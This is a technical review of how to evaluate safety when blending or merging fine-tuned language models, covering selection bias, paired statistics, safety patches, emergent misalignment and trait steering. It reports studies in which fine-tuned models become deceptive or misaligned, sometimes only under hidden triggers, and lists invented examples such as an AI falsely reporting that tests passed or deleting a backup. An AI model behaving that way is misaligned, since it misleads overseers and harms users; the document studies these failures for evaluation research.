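Greedy decoding doesn't remove this uncertainty. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions with evenly spread difficulty, one greedy answer per question leaves as much variance in the average score as one sampled answer does. Averaging many sampled answers per question removes up to two thirds of that variance. In a sweep, sampling several answers per prompt would also show how a blend behaves when users retry.

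Judges add errors that these formulas omit. The judge in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* matched human labels on only 79 of 100 answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

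Choosing the blend with the highest measured score adds an upward bias to that score. Suppose nine blends all have a true task score of 70, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the nine measured scores will average about 73. A developer who reports that score will therefore overstate the blend's true score by about 3 points on average, even though each measurement is unbiased by itself.

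For k equally good blends, the average overstatement is

$$\text{bias}=c_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the error and ρ is the correlation between the blends' errors. The factor c_k is 0.85 for three blends, 1.49 for nine and about 2 for thirty. If every blend answers the same prompts, an unusually easy set raises all their scores together and gives no blend an advantage. With ρ = 0.75, the bias for nine blends falls from 3 points to 1.5. The bias also shrinks if one blend is truly well ahead of the rest.

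Shared questions don't eliminate the problem in practice. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied 14 public benchmarks on which all models attempt the same tasks, and estimated that the top score was 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. The estimate was 0.9 points for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair with 500 tasks and 173 entries. Its record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

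Their method would work for a sweep without any new model runs:

1. Draw a smaller set of prompts at random from the test, with replacement, and find the blend that scores best on it.
2. Record how far that blend's score on the smaller set exceeds its score on the full test.
3. Repeat thousands of times and average the results.
4. Multiply the average by √(m/N), where m is the size of the smaller set and N that of the full test, because smaller sets are noisier.

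The result is an estimate of the bias, which is then subtracted from the winner's score. Xu and colleagues tested this correction by choosing winners on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. It reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The same bias affects safety limits in the other direction. A blend with a true ASR of 6% has more than a one-in-five chance of measuring 5% or less on 330 prompts. If several blends are slightly over a 5% limit, there is a good chance one will pass, and the rule may then select it because it is more capable.

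### Testing the chosen blend

The simplest remedy is to choose λ on one set of prompts and report scores from another. HEx-PHI has 30 requests in each category, so each set could have 15 per category. Halving the number of prompts makes the margins of error about 1.4 times as wide, but the score from the second set is free of selection bias. Testing on a different benchmark, as SLIM did with its held-out benchmarks, also shows whether the choice carries over.

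The test set must not be used to choose λ. If a developer sees a bad result on it and tries another λ, the test set has become part of the selection. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect of repeated selection on the same items. After 19 rounds, the gains were overstated by 10.8 points with 16 selection items, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIREN, a method that repeatedly splits the prompts in two, uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and averages the results. This makes better use of a small test, but the published settings would suit a sweep poorly. Each candidate's weight is proportional to e^s, where s is its score between 0 and 1. A blend that scores 10 points more than another gets only 1.1 times its weight, so the final figure is close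 to an average over all the blends. A developer who will deploy only the best blend needs a rule that gives the highest scorers much more of the weight.

Other methods start from the limit and test whether the data show that a blend is below it. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes a family of such tests. Suppose the limit is an ASR of 5% and the test has 330 prompts. A blend with a true rate of exactly 5% would give nine or fewer harmful answers about 3% of the time, and ten or fewer about 6% of the time. To keep the risk of passing an unsafe blend below 5%, the test should therefore allow at most nine harmful answers, a measured rate of 2.7%.

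Testing nine blends this way raises the chance that an unsafe one passes. Dividing the 5% risk equally among the nine tests corrects for this but lowers the allowance from nine harmful answers to six. A developer can instead test the blends in a fixed order, starting nearest the safe endpoint, moving towards the tuned endpoint and stopping at the first failure. This procedure can approve an unsafe blend only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes. The risk of that is at most 5%, so each test can keep the allowance of nine.

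Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, extend this to several limits at once. They use one part of the data to find the frontier and order its members, and the other part to test them. The guarantee applies to prompts like those in the test and relies on the judge's labels, so a blend that passes on plain requests may still fail against jailbreaks.

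Comparing two blends calls for a different calculation. Suppose blend A gives 33 harmful answers to 330 prompts and blend B gives 20, a difference of 3.9 points. Treating the two results as independent gives a margin of 4.1 points, so the difference could be noise. But both blends answered the same prompts. If 17 prompts drew harmful answers from both, 16 from A alone and 3 from B alone, only the last 19 tell us which blend is safer. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the differences on individual prompts:

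$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i\left(d_i-\bar d\right)^2}$$

Here d_i is 1 if only A's answer to prompt i is harmful, −1 if only B's is, and 0 otherwise. The margin falls to 2.6 points, so B is probably safer. Neighbouring blends tend to fail on the same prompts, which makes pairing especially useful in a sweep. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method from two models to many.

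Even paired comparisons need a fairly large test set. In Miller's example, detecting a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time takes about 970 questions. Most safety test sets are smaller than that, so many sweeps can't reliably rank neighbouring blends.

The result also depends on the training run, because fine-tuning again with a different random seed gives a different endpoint and therefore a different path. Testing more prompts won't measure this variation. If three runs have ASRs of 4%, 8% and 15% at the same λ, none of the three blends a developer could deploy has the average ASR of 9%. It is safer to choose a λ at which every run stays within the limit, then test the blend meant for release. Plots should show an interval at every λ, labelled to indicate whether it covers variation across prompts, training runs or both.

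### One coefficient for many users

A company that fine-tunes models for customers may have to choose one repair strength for all of them without knowing what data they will bring. Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *TRACE* by varying the coefficient γ in RESTA, which adds γ times a safety vector to a fine-tuned model. They applied the same values of γ to two models. The first represented a malicious customer and was trained on PureBad, a set of 500 harmful examples. The second represented an honest customer and was trained on SamSum, a set of dialogues with summaries.

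As γ increased, the share of safe responses from the PureBad model rose from 10.5% to 74.4%. Over the same range, the SamSum model's score for summaries fell from 50.4% to 6.3%.

The two axes of the plot therefore come from different models. Each point has the form

$$\big(\,S(\theta_{\text{PureBad}}+\gamma\delta_{\text{safe}}),\;U(\theta_{\text{SamSum}}+\gamma\delta_{\text{safe}})\,\big)$$

where S is the safety rate and U the task score. No single model has both scores. The curve shows what a company can offer these two customers with one setting, and any setting strong enough to make the PureBad model mostly safe would ruin the SamSum model.

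This design can't show how repair trades task performance for safety in an individual model. The plot has no task score for the PureBad model and no safety score for the SamSum model, which may have needed little repair. A company that could identify the malicious customer could use a large γ for that customer's model and a small γ for the other, largely avoiding the trade-off in the plot.

The result also depends on which fine-tuned models appear in the plot. In a separate test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with γ = 1, a model trained on 100 harmful examples from another set, ShadowAlignment, reached 99% safety after RESTA, while the PureBad version reached only 15%. The SamSum version scored 49% on its task at the same γ, compared with 51% without repair. A plot that paired ShadowAlignment with SamSum would therefore have shown almost no trade-off. The range of γ matters too. Li, He and colleagues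 extended each sweep until safety or task performance reached an extreme, so a very low score at one end is partly a result of that choice.

The paper's own method, TRACE, trains a better patch instead of searching for a better coefficient. It alternates between two steps. First it fine-tunes a copy of the base model a little further on harmful and ordinary examples, as customers might. Then it freezes that copy and trains a small LoRA patch to make it refuse harmful requests while still handling ordinary ones. Repeating these steps trains the patch on increasingly damaged copies. The company later adds the patch at full strength to every customer's model built on the same base.

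On the same two models, TRACE reached 99.7% safety and a summary score of 50.4%. When RESTA's sweep used TRACE's patch instead of its usual vector, it reached 97.8% safety and a summary score of 46.3%, so most of the improvement came from the patch. The patch had to be trained along the whole sequence of damaged models, because training it only on the last one left safety at 9.0%, about the same as no repair.

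Another experiment measured safety and task performance on the same model, after training on a mixture of PureBad and ordinary task data. TRACE kept safety at 94% or higher in all six cases, and its task scores were within 1.7 points of those of the unrepaired models. The experiment is better evidence about individual models than the two-customer plot, though it tested each method at only one strength. Its results contradict the claim that TRACE consistently dominates the alternatives. On Qwen3.5-9B trained with mathematics data, TRACE and another method, SafeDelta, both reached 100% safety, but SafeDelta scored 78% on mathematics and TRACE scored 57%.

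The size of TRACE's safety gain depends heavily on the judge. In the main results, a safety classifier rated 10% or fewer of the unrepaired PureBad models' responses safe. In the appendix, a language model using StrongREJECT's grading instructions counted 58% of the responses as refusals before repair and 96% after. If both judges scored the same responses, nearly half were refusals that the classifier rated unsafe. TRACE's gain is 38 points on the second measure, compared with about 90 on the first.

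Li, He and colleagues did not test the patch for over-refusal, which they leave to future work. The appendix adds MMLU, on which the patched base model lost 0.3 points, but a model can keep a high multiple-choice score while refusing far more requests. The summaries, database queries and mathematics problems would show if a model refused ordinary work, but none of them resembles a harmless request that sounds dangerous. A patched model that refused to explain how to kill a Python process could still get the same scores.

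## Harms that a refusal rate does not register

A blend can decline openly dangerous requests, answer harmless ones and keep its mathematics, and still do harm in ordinary use. A refusal test sends a model requests that almost anyone would recognise as harmful, and a judge records whether the model declines. Declining is the right response to every prompt in the set. The test therefore gives no information about situations in which the right response is a good answer, as in these invented examples:

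| Failure | Request | Harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing degrees of harm | Sort a clinic's messages by risk | Gives a suicide threat and a question about vitamins the same grade |
| Bad advice | What dose of a painkiller suits a toddler? | States an adult dose |
| Flattery | Is it wise to put all my savings into one share? | Praises the user's boldness |
| Dishonesty | Did the software pass its tests? | Says yes, although the tests never ran |
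| Bias | Rank these two equally good job applicants | Puts the one with a foreign name second |
| Misplaced confidence | Do these two medicines interact? | Gives a wrong answer as a certainty |
| Harmful action | Free some space on this computer | Deletes the only backup |

None of these requests calls for a refusal, so a model could fail all seven with an attack success rate (ASR) of zero.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction in a benchmark of eight behaviours. A refusal counts as a success for four of them, including dangerous content and help with weapons. For the other four (hallucination, flattery, deception and discrimination), the benchmark excludes refusals from the calculation because they contain nothing to compare with a correct answer.

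### Blends that refuse attacks but no longer grade harm

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT on CARES, a set of medical prompts with four grades of harm, and another on WildJailbreak, which trains models to refuse disguised harmful requests. To combine the two kinds of safety training, they merged the copies in equal shares by four methods.

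| Model | Harm graded correctly | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Trained to grade | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear blend | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP blend | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES blend | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES blend | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

All four blends score nearly as well as the refusal model on refusal rate, but none would be of any use for sorting medical messages by risk.

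It is less clear that the blends lost the ability to recognise harm, which is how Choudhary and colleagues describe the result. Guessing among four equally common grades would score 25%, but the original model scores 0.3%, probably because it almost never writes a grade in the required form. The blends may likewise have refused or answered the medical prompts instead of grading them. Comparing the probabilities a blend assigns to the four grades would show whether it could still tell the grades apart.

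The refusal column has a similar problem, because a refusal rate can't distinguish a useless response from full compliance. The grading model refuses only 0.8% of attacks, but if it responds to an attack with a grade, as its training suggests, the attacker gets nothing useful.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the collapse to the difference in size between the two updates. WildJailbreak supplied about 262,000 training examples and CARES about 9,000. In every layer, the refusal task vector was four to five times as long as the grading one. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they did not cancel each other out. TIES favours larger changes, and where the two updates disagreed in sign, it kept the refusal update's sign 73.5% of the time.

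This account suits TIES better than linear averaging. An equal linear blend is

$$\theta=\theta_0+\tfrac12\,\tau_{\text{grade}}+\tfrac12\,\tau_{\text{refuse}}$$

so it contains half of the grading vector however long the refusal vector is. The study lacks a simple control, which is the original model plus half the grading vector alone. If that model already fails to grade, the halving did the damage and refusal overwrote nothing. If it grades well, the refusal update is to blame, perhaps because the blend refuses before it gets as far as a grade.

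Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples to separate the effect of update size from that of the amount of data. This cut the number of large weight changes about fortyfold. Grading accuracy did not recover in the linear blend (10.5%) or the TIES blend (0.4%). In the DARE-TIES blend, it rose from 0.8% to 20.0%, while refusal of attacks fell from 85.3% to 29.2%, about the original model's rate. They interpret the experiment as causal evidence that update size explains the results. It supports that explanation for DARE-TIES, which discards changes at random, but counts against it for linear averaging. They acknowledge that the retrained refusal model was also weaker before merging, at 77.0%. Scaling the two original vectors to equal length before merging would be a cleaner test, which they leave to future work.

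They also searched for the attention heads (the components that move information between words) that each model needs. The linear blend still needed 43% of the heads that only the grading model had needed and 82% of those that only the refusal model had needed. For SLERP, the figures were 67% and 71%. But SLERP and linear averaging produce almost the same model here, so such a large difference between their results suggests the search is too noisy to be of much use.

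The study covers a small model, one pair of skills, and only half-and-half blends. Nobody knows whether a blend with a 20% or 30% share of the refusal model would have kept both skills. A sweep over blend ratios could answer that, but only if it measured grading as well as refusal.

### Bad advice along a path

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* measures both the narrow and the broad bad behaviour along a path from a misaligned LoRA adapter (λ = 0) to one trained on a harmless task (λ = 1).

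The test for broad misalignment has eight everyday questions, such as what to do when bored or how to make a quick buck. A matching set adapts the same questions to the field of the bad advice. For example, the person who wants to make a quick buck is now a doctor. A judge labels the answers. The table gives the misalignment rate of linear merges as a percentage of the rate at λ = 0.

| Behaviour | λ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
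|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, broad | 85 | 55 | 36 | 34 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, narrow | 85 | 70 | 57 | 50 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, broad | 63 | 44 | 25 | 16 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, narrow | 82 | 69 | 53 | 46 | 12 |

The broad misbehaviour fades before the narrow behaviour does. In a larger run on Qwen's medical adapter, 10% of the broad misbehaviour remained at λ = 0.4, compared with 37% of the bad medical advice. Across four adapters and seven values of λ, the narrow behaviour was significantly more persistent in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the broad misbehaviour was never significantly more persistent. The judge's labels are reasonably trustworthy, with a κ of 0.79 against a second language model and 0.80 against one person who labelled 62 answers.

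A developer who tested the λ = 0.4 blend with general questions would find almost no problems, even though it still gave bad medical advice at a third of the original rate. A refusal test would also miss this, since neither the general nor the medical questions are ones a model should refuse. The useful test is a set of harmless questions from the same field as the fine-tuning data.

Blending also does little to reduce broad misalignment when both models have it. The same experiments merged an adapter trained on bad medical advice with one trained on risky financial advice. At every λ from 0.1 to 0.6, the blend kept 83% to 96% of the broad misalignment expected from a weighted average of the two. An even blend with the harmless adapter kept 1% or less. All of these merges combined adapters, so the behaviours might fade in a different order when every weight changes.

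Dilution can hide bad behaviour as well as remove it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) diluted the training data instead of the weights. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions, even when the code made up 90% of the data. A mixture with only 20% insecure code produced a rate of 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string.

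Whether weight blends have such triggers is an open question. A tester can easily check by rewording existing prompts to resemble the fine-tuning data and running both versions at each λ.

### Where these behaviours move with refusal

The sweep of misaligned adapters has no refusal score. Domingues and colleagues measured refusal alongside their eight behaviours, though on fine-tuned models rather than blends. They fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then excluded test prompts from the same field as the training data. For each behaviour they report the rise in its rate as a share of the largest rise possible:

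$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every scored answer now shows the behaviour. These are averages over the thirteen datasets:

| Model | Change in refusal rate (points) | Δ, dangerous content | Δ, deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.3 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.1 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | −2.8 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
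| Qwen3-32B | −1.6 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.9 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +2.5 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +3.8 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

Models whose refusal rates fell more generally produced more dangerous content (rank correlation 0.67). The drop in refusals had almost no correlation with deception (0.02). All three Gemma models refused slightly more often after fine-tuning but deceived much more.

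Eight models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, and an average over thirteen datasets could hide rises and falls in refusal that cancel out. The deception figures also look larger than the changes in the raw rates. The models already gave deceptive answers to between 46% and 70% of the relevant prompts before fine-tuning, so Gemma-4-31B's 0.43 corresponds to a rise of roughly 13 to 23 points. That is still a large change for a model whose refusal rate moved by less than one point. Qwen3.8-27B's zeros may reflect the training more than the model, since LoRA left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

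A single score for broad misalignment has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Models fine-tuned on one dataset of wrong mathematics gave no misaligned answers to the eight everyday questions, but their deception score rose by 0.31. Across all 104 fine-tuned models, the eight-question score correlated well (0.84) with the average of the eight behaviours, but it was a poor indicator of which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical eight-question scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

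### Editing the weights for one trait

Other researchers change a trait directly by adding or subtracting a vector. In contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger introduced in 2025, one copy of a model learns a behaviour, another learns its opposite, and the difference between their weights is the vector.

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) avoid the fine-tuning in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*. They compare a model's internal activity when it shows a trait with its activity when it doesn't, then convert the difference into a small weight change. They tested three traits on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a system prompt that encouraged the trait being tested. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100.

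| Vector subtracted | Evil | Hallucination | Flattery | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 68.3 |
| Evil | 0.5 | 93.8 | 71.3 | 68.3 |
| Hallucination | 26.2 | 1.9 | 50.6 | 68.5 |
| Flattery | 63.3 | 89.3 | 14.6 | 68.4 |

Subtracting the "evil" vector almost eliminated malice, but the model still invented facts nearly as often as before. Improvement in the most alarming trait was therefore weak evidence that the others had improved. The traits were more closely linked in Qwen-2.5-7B, where subtracting the hallucination vector also reduced evil from 69.9 to 0.0 and flattery from 64.7 to 6.6.

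The capability scores barely reflect these changes. When Perin and colleagues used Fierro and Roger's method to add the evil vector to Llama, without the encouraging prompt, the trait score rose from 0 to 90.7 and MMLU fell by only half a point. Subtracting the method's hallucination vector reduced hallucination from 97.5 to 3.3 and lowered MMLU only from 68.3% to 64.2%, even though accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems fell from 77.1% to 0.3%. These results come from a rival team using its own settings, so they may not show the older method at its best.

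Trait scores also depend on the test. Subtracting Perin's flattery vector cut the score above by 77 points, but on a separate test of whether the model agrees with a user's political opinions, the rate of agreement fell from 83.5% to 75.3%.

These main results use one chosen strength per trait and method, so they don't trace a curve. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël varied the strength of an edit targeting flattery. In ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion weights, the behaviour was concentrated in one layer, and the more Noël compressed the main direction of that layer's weights, the less often the model sided with a mistaken user. The test is a forced choice between answers, so it needs no judge and is practical for a sweep. Neither study's main results include a refusal rate, so they can't show whether a more candid model also became more willing to help with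 harmful requests.

### Honesty and bias in merged models

In *Mix Data or Merge Models? Balancing the Helpfulness, Honesty, and Harmlessness*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained five versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct for different mixtures of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, merged them using thirteen methods, and scored the merged models on both honesty and refusal. (Aakanksha and colleagues' multilingual study has the same main title.) Honesty here means avoiding invented facts, and higher scores are better in every column.

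| Mistral model | Honesty | Safety (SaladBench) | Harmless requests answered (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Trained for helpfulness and harmlessness | 50.6 | 79.8 | 86.1 |
| TIES merge | 58.7 | 82.2 | 81.1 |
| DELLA-TIES merge | 56.1 | 82.0 | 84.3 |
| RESM merge (their own method) | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

Seven of the thirteen merges improved on the original model in both safety and over-refusal, but all thirteen scored lower on honesty. The DELLA-TIES merge would dominate the original on a plot of safety against over-refusal, even though its honesty score fell by six points. Much of the loss probably came from the version trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, whose honesty score had fallen by nearly twelve.

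On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, honesty rose in twelve of the thirteen merges, so blending doesn't generally make models less honest. Whether honesty rises or falls depends on the model, and the two refusal scores do not predict which will happen. Several of the differences are only a point or two and could be noise. The experiment compares methods, not coefficients, so it can't show where on a path honesty begins to fall.

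Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, measured how bias changes with the merging coefficient. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B per gender group to detect hate speech in tweets, then added all the task vectors to the original model with the same coefficient, which they varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They measured the gaps between groups in the share of tweets flagged and in error rates. For example, a model that flags 30% of tweets about women and 20% of tweets about men has a gap of 10 percentage points on the first measure.

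Accuracy peaked at about λ = 0.2, where both gaps were relatively large, so choosing λ by accuracy would have selected one of the more biased blends. Beyond 0.3, the gaps narrowed and accuracy stayed competitive with ordinary fine-tuning. In a related experiment, giving extra weight to the vector for Native Americans widened the gaps but left accuracy stable.

A small gap between groups doesn't show that a model works well, because a model that flags nothing has no gap at all. Some groups also had little data, with only 114 tweets about non-binary people. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues offer a bound on the gap to explain the curve, but the bound assumes that the coefficients add up to the number of groups. In a sweep with equal coefficients, that is true only at λ = 1.

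A hate-speech classifier never refuses, so this sweep cannot show whether bias and refusal change together. A chat model's bias needs its own test, such as BBQ, a set of questions designed to draw out stereotypes. *BYOL* (2026) used BBQ on blends of Gemma-3 with versions adapted to Chichewa and Māori. The blends stayed close to the original on bias and toxicity, while the unblended adapted models did worse. However, the published sweep of the blending coefficient λ for Chichewa measured only language ability, on which 0.6 did best. Running BBQ at the other coefficients would have shown whether a slightly different blend was less biased.

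### Actions instead of answers

An agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable, as in the deleted backup example. Scoring such harm requires a simulated computer or workplace where the tester can inspect what the model did.

*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) shows how such a sweep could work, using models that control robots. It subtracts α times the task vector for one skill, then tests the edited model on that skill and a set of control tasks. The chosen α is the smallest at which the model never succeeds at the target skill, with performance on the control tasks as the tie-breaker. The skills are ordinary, so the experiment doesn't measure harm. A safety sweep could use the same design, with harmful actions as the target and ordinary jobs as the controls. The controls would help identify agents that complete no harmful actions only because they are too damaged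 to use their tools.

### What to run at each coefficient

Refusal tests are worth using because they have fixed prompts, take minutes per model and allow comparison between papers. They also track a real harm, since a model that has stopped refusing will help anyone who openly asks for something dangerous, and fine-tuning often has this effect. Scores for deception or hallucination depend on less proven judges, and Domingues and colleagues had only one person check theirs.

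Those advantages justify running a refusal test at every λ, but they are a weaker reason to run only that test. Calibration, forced-choice tests of flattery, multiple-choice tests of bias and graded lists of harms can all be scored without a judge. Only tests of open-ended advice and agent tasks clearly take more resources.

The full benchmark of Domingues and colleagues has 3,202 prompts, with ten answers to each open-ended one, which is a lot to run at every point on a path. A smaller set with 100 prompts per behaviour would have a margin of error of at most about 10 points. That is small enough to detect a collapse in grading like the one in Choudhary's blends, but too large to rank neighbouring blends. The prompts should include innocent questions from the same field as the fine-tuning data, because bad advice lasted longest there, and copies of standard questions reworded to resemble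 that data.

Adding all these scores to a Pareto plot would put nearly every blend on the frontier, so they work better as limits. A developer can rule out any blend that is clearly worse than the released model on any of them, then compare refusal, over-refusal and capability among the rest. If seven independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, a sound blend has about a 30% chance of failing at least one, so it makes sense to retest a blend on new prompts before rejecting it for a narrow failure.

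## Comparing merged models with retrained ones

A developer who already has one model with the right skill and another with the right refusals wants to know whether a blend of them is better than anything else within easy reach. A researcher with data and a fixed number of GPU-hours must instead decide whether to train two specialists and merge them or train one model on everything. Papers often test the developer's case and then draw conclusions about the researcher's.

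When the endpoint models already exist, merging them takes little compute beyond testing. The merged model should beat both endpoints, random routing between them (the chord), and a short round of safety training on the more capable endpoint. A comparison of which method makes better use of the same resources must also count the data and compute used to train the endpoints. The baseline is then the best model that the same data and compute could produce without merging.

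Retraining has a dial too. A model trained on a mixture in which a share r of the examples concerns safety roughly minimises

$$L_r(\theta)=(1-r)\,L_{\text{cap}}(\theta)+r\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where the two terms on the right are its errors on capability and safety examples. Changing r gives a series of models, just as changing λ does, but each new r takes a training run and each new λ takes only an average. A study that compares a whole interpolation path with a single value of r is comparing a frontier with one point.

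### A sweep on both sides

An early study came closer to a fair comparison than most later ones. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions (λ = 0), then trained it further with RLHF (λ = 1). In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model trained on those answers. Over ten rounds, the reward rose, while translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse.

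They compared blends of the two models with six other ways to limit this forgetting:

| Method | How it limits forgetting | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Ends RLHF before the tenth round | 2, 4, 6 and 8 rounds |
| Weight penalties | Discourage movement away from the original weights | Five strengths for each of two penalties |
| LoRA | Confines the change to a few directions | Several ranks, most of which gave poor reward |
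| Distillation | Keeps the outputs close to the original model's | Three strengths |
| Replay | Mixes pre-training text into the RLHF data | Five amounts, from 0.25 to 4 times the RLHF data |
| KL penalty | Lowers the reward for answers that the original model finds improbable | Three strengths |

Weight averaging gave a better frontier than nearly all of the retraining methods. The main exception was replay, which did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common-sense questions and translation. At its highest setting, replay used about 1.6 billion tokens of pre-training text, only 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion available, so that sample may have included almost no examples of many skills.

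The data were reasonably well matched, because the penalty methods trained on answers collected during the same kind of RLHF run. Averaging would compare even better if compute were counted, since each new penalty strength needs its own training run. Among the alternatives, only early stopping produces extra models without further training. The main weakness of the comparison is that it tests some methods at too few settings. The three distillation strengths span a factor of 10,000, so a much better value could lie between them.

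The alignment axis is also less specific than an attack success rate. It is the score from a reward model trained on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness together, so a merged model could keep a high score while its refusals changed. The study is good evidence that averaging can reduce the alignment tax in a small model, but much weaker evidence about harmful compliance.

### Giving layers different shares

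Lin and colleagues explain the result with a toy classifier that relies on many weak features. Each of two models uses n features and shares a fraction s of them with the other, and each feature fails with probability p. Let ξ be the average accuracy that the two tasks gain when the models are averaged. The gain is larger for similar tasks than for unrelated ones by

$$\xi_{\text{similar}}-\xi_{\text{unrelated}}=F_p\!\left(q\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{1+s}}\right)-F_p(q),\qquad q=(1-p)\sqrt{n}$$

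where F_p is a cumulative distribution function, so it never falls as its input grows. If the models use exactly the same features, s = 1 and the difference is zero. If they share none, the first input is √2 times the second. Averaging should therefore help most where two tasks need similar things and the models have learned different ways of doing them.

Early layers seem to fit this description, since most language tasks depend on things like word meaning. To test the idea, the researchers split the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, leaving the rest as they were after RLHF. Averaging only the first block raised both the reward and the benchmark scores. This agreement with the theory is only suggestive, because the theory covers a one-layer classifier.

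Their method, heterogeneous model averaging, gives each of K blocks its own share of the RLHF model and keeps the mean share fixed at α:

$$\max_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{reward}\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1K\sum_k\alpha_k=\alpha$$

Optimizing the shares directly would mean running reinforcement learning again. Instead, the researchers take about 2,000 highly rewarded answers from the RLHF model and choose the shares that make those answers most probable. Dividing the model into three blocks gave a slightly better frontier than six or nine. With more blocks, the reward kept rising while reading comprehension fell, which looks like overfitting. AdaMerging, an older method that tunes a share for every layer, had a similar problem. When the researchers tuned its 26 shares on reading comprehension, the blend did poorly on common-sense questions.

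With α = 0.2, the layer-wise blend raised the win rate of a larger model, Zephyr-7B-β, from 8.1% to 9.3% and its reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. Zephyr-7B-Gemma's win rate rose only from 11.3% to 11.5%. GPT-4 judged these win rates, and because of a limited quota the researchers had it compare the layer-wise blends only with the unblended models, so these results don't show whether using different shares per layer works better than plain averaging. The evidence that it does comes from their reward-model plots, where the layer-wise frontier is consistently ahead.

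The recommended value of 0.2 is a little puzzling because, under the paper's formula, it gives a blend that is only one-fifth RLHF model, yet the paper reports no loss of alignment reward. The plots may use the opposite convention, so anyone copying the value should check which model each end of the scale represents.

### One ratio against a search

Aakanksha and colleagues compared merging with data mixing more directly. They trained versions of Aya 23 on 0%, 15% and 100% safety data, then merged the 0% and 100% versions and used the 15% version as the baseline. These are the results after DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Both scores are averages over six languages, relative to the base model.

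| Model | Change in harmful outputs, % | Win rate, % | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% safety data | −39.2 | 70.7 | No |
| 15% safety data (the baseline) | −54.7 | 71.0 | No |
| 100% safety data | −68.2 | 75.0 | Yes |
| Linear merge | −48.6 | 75.0 | No |
| SLERP merge | −57.8 | 78.0 | Yes |
| TIES merge | −65.1 | 63.6 | No |
| DARE-TIES merge | −55.9 | 78.5 | Yes |

The paper concludes that merging outperforms mixing, and SLERP and DARE-TIES do beat the 15% mix on both axes. But so does the model trained only on safety data, which reduces harm by 13.5 points more than the mix and has a win rate 4 points higher. It also dominates the TIES merge, and it reduces harm more than the linear merge at the same win rate.

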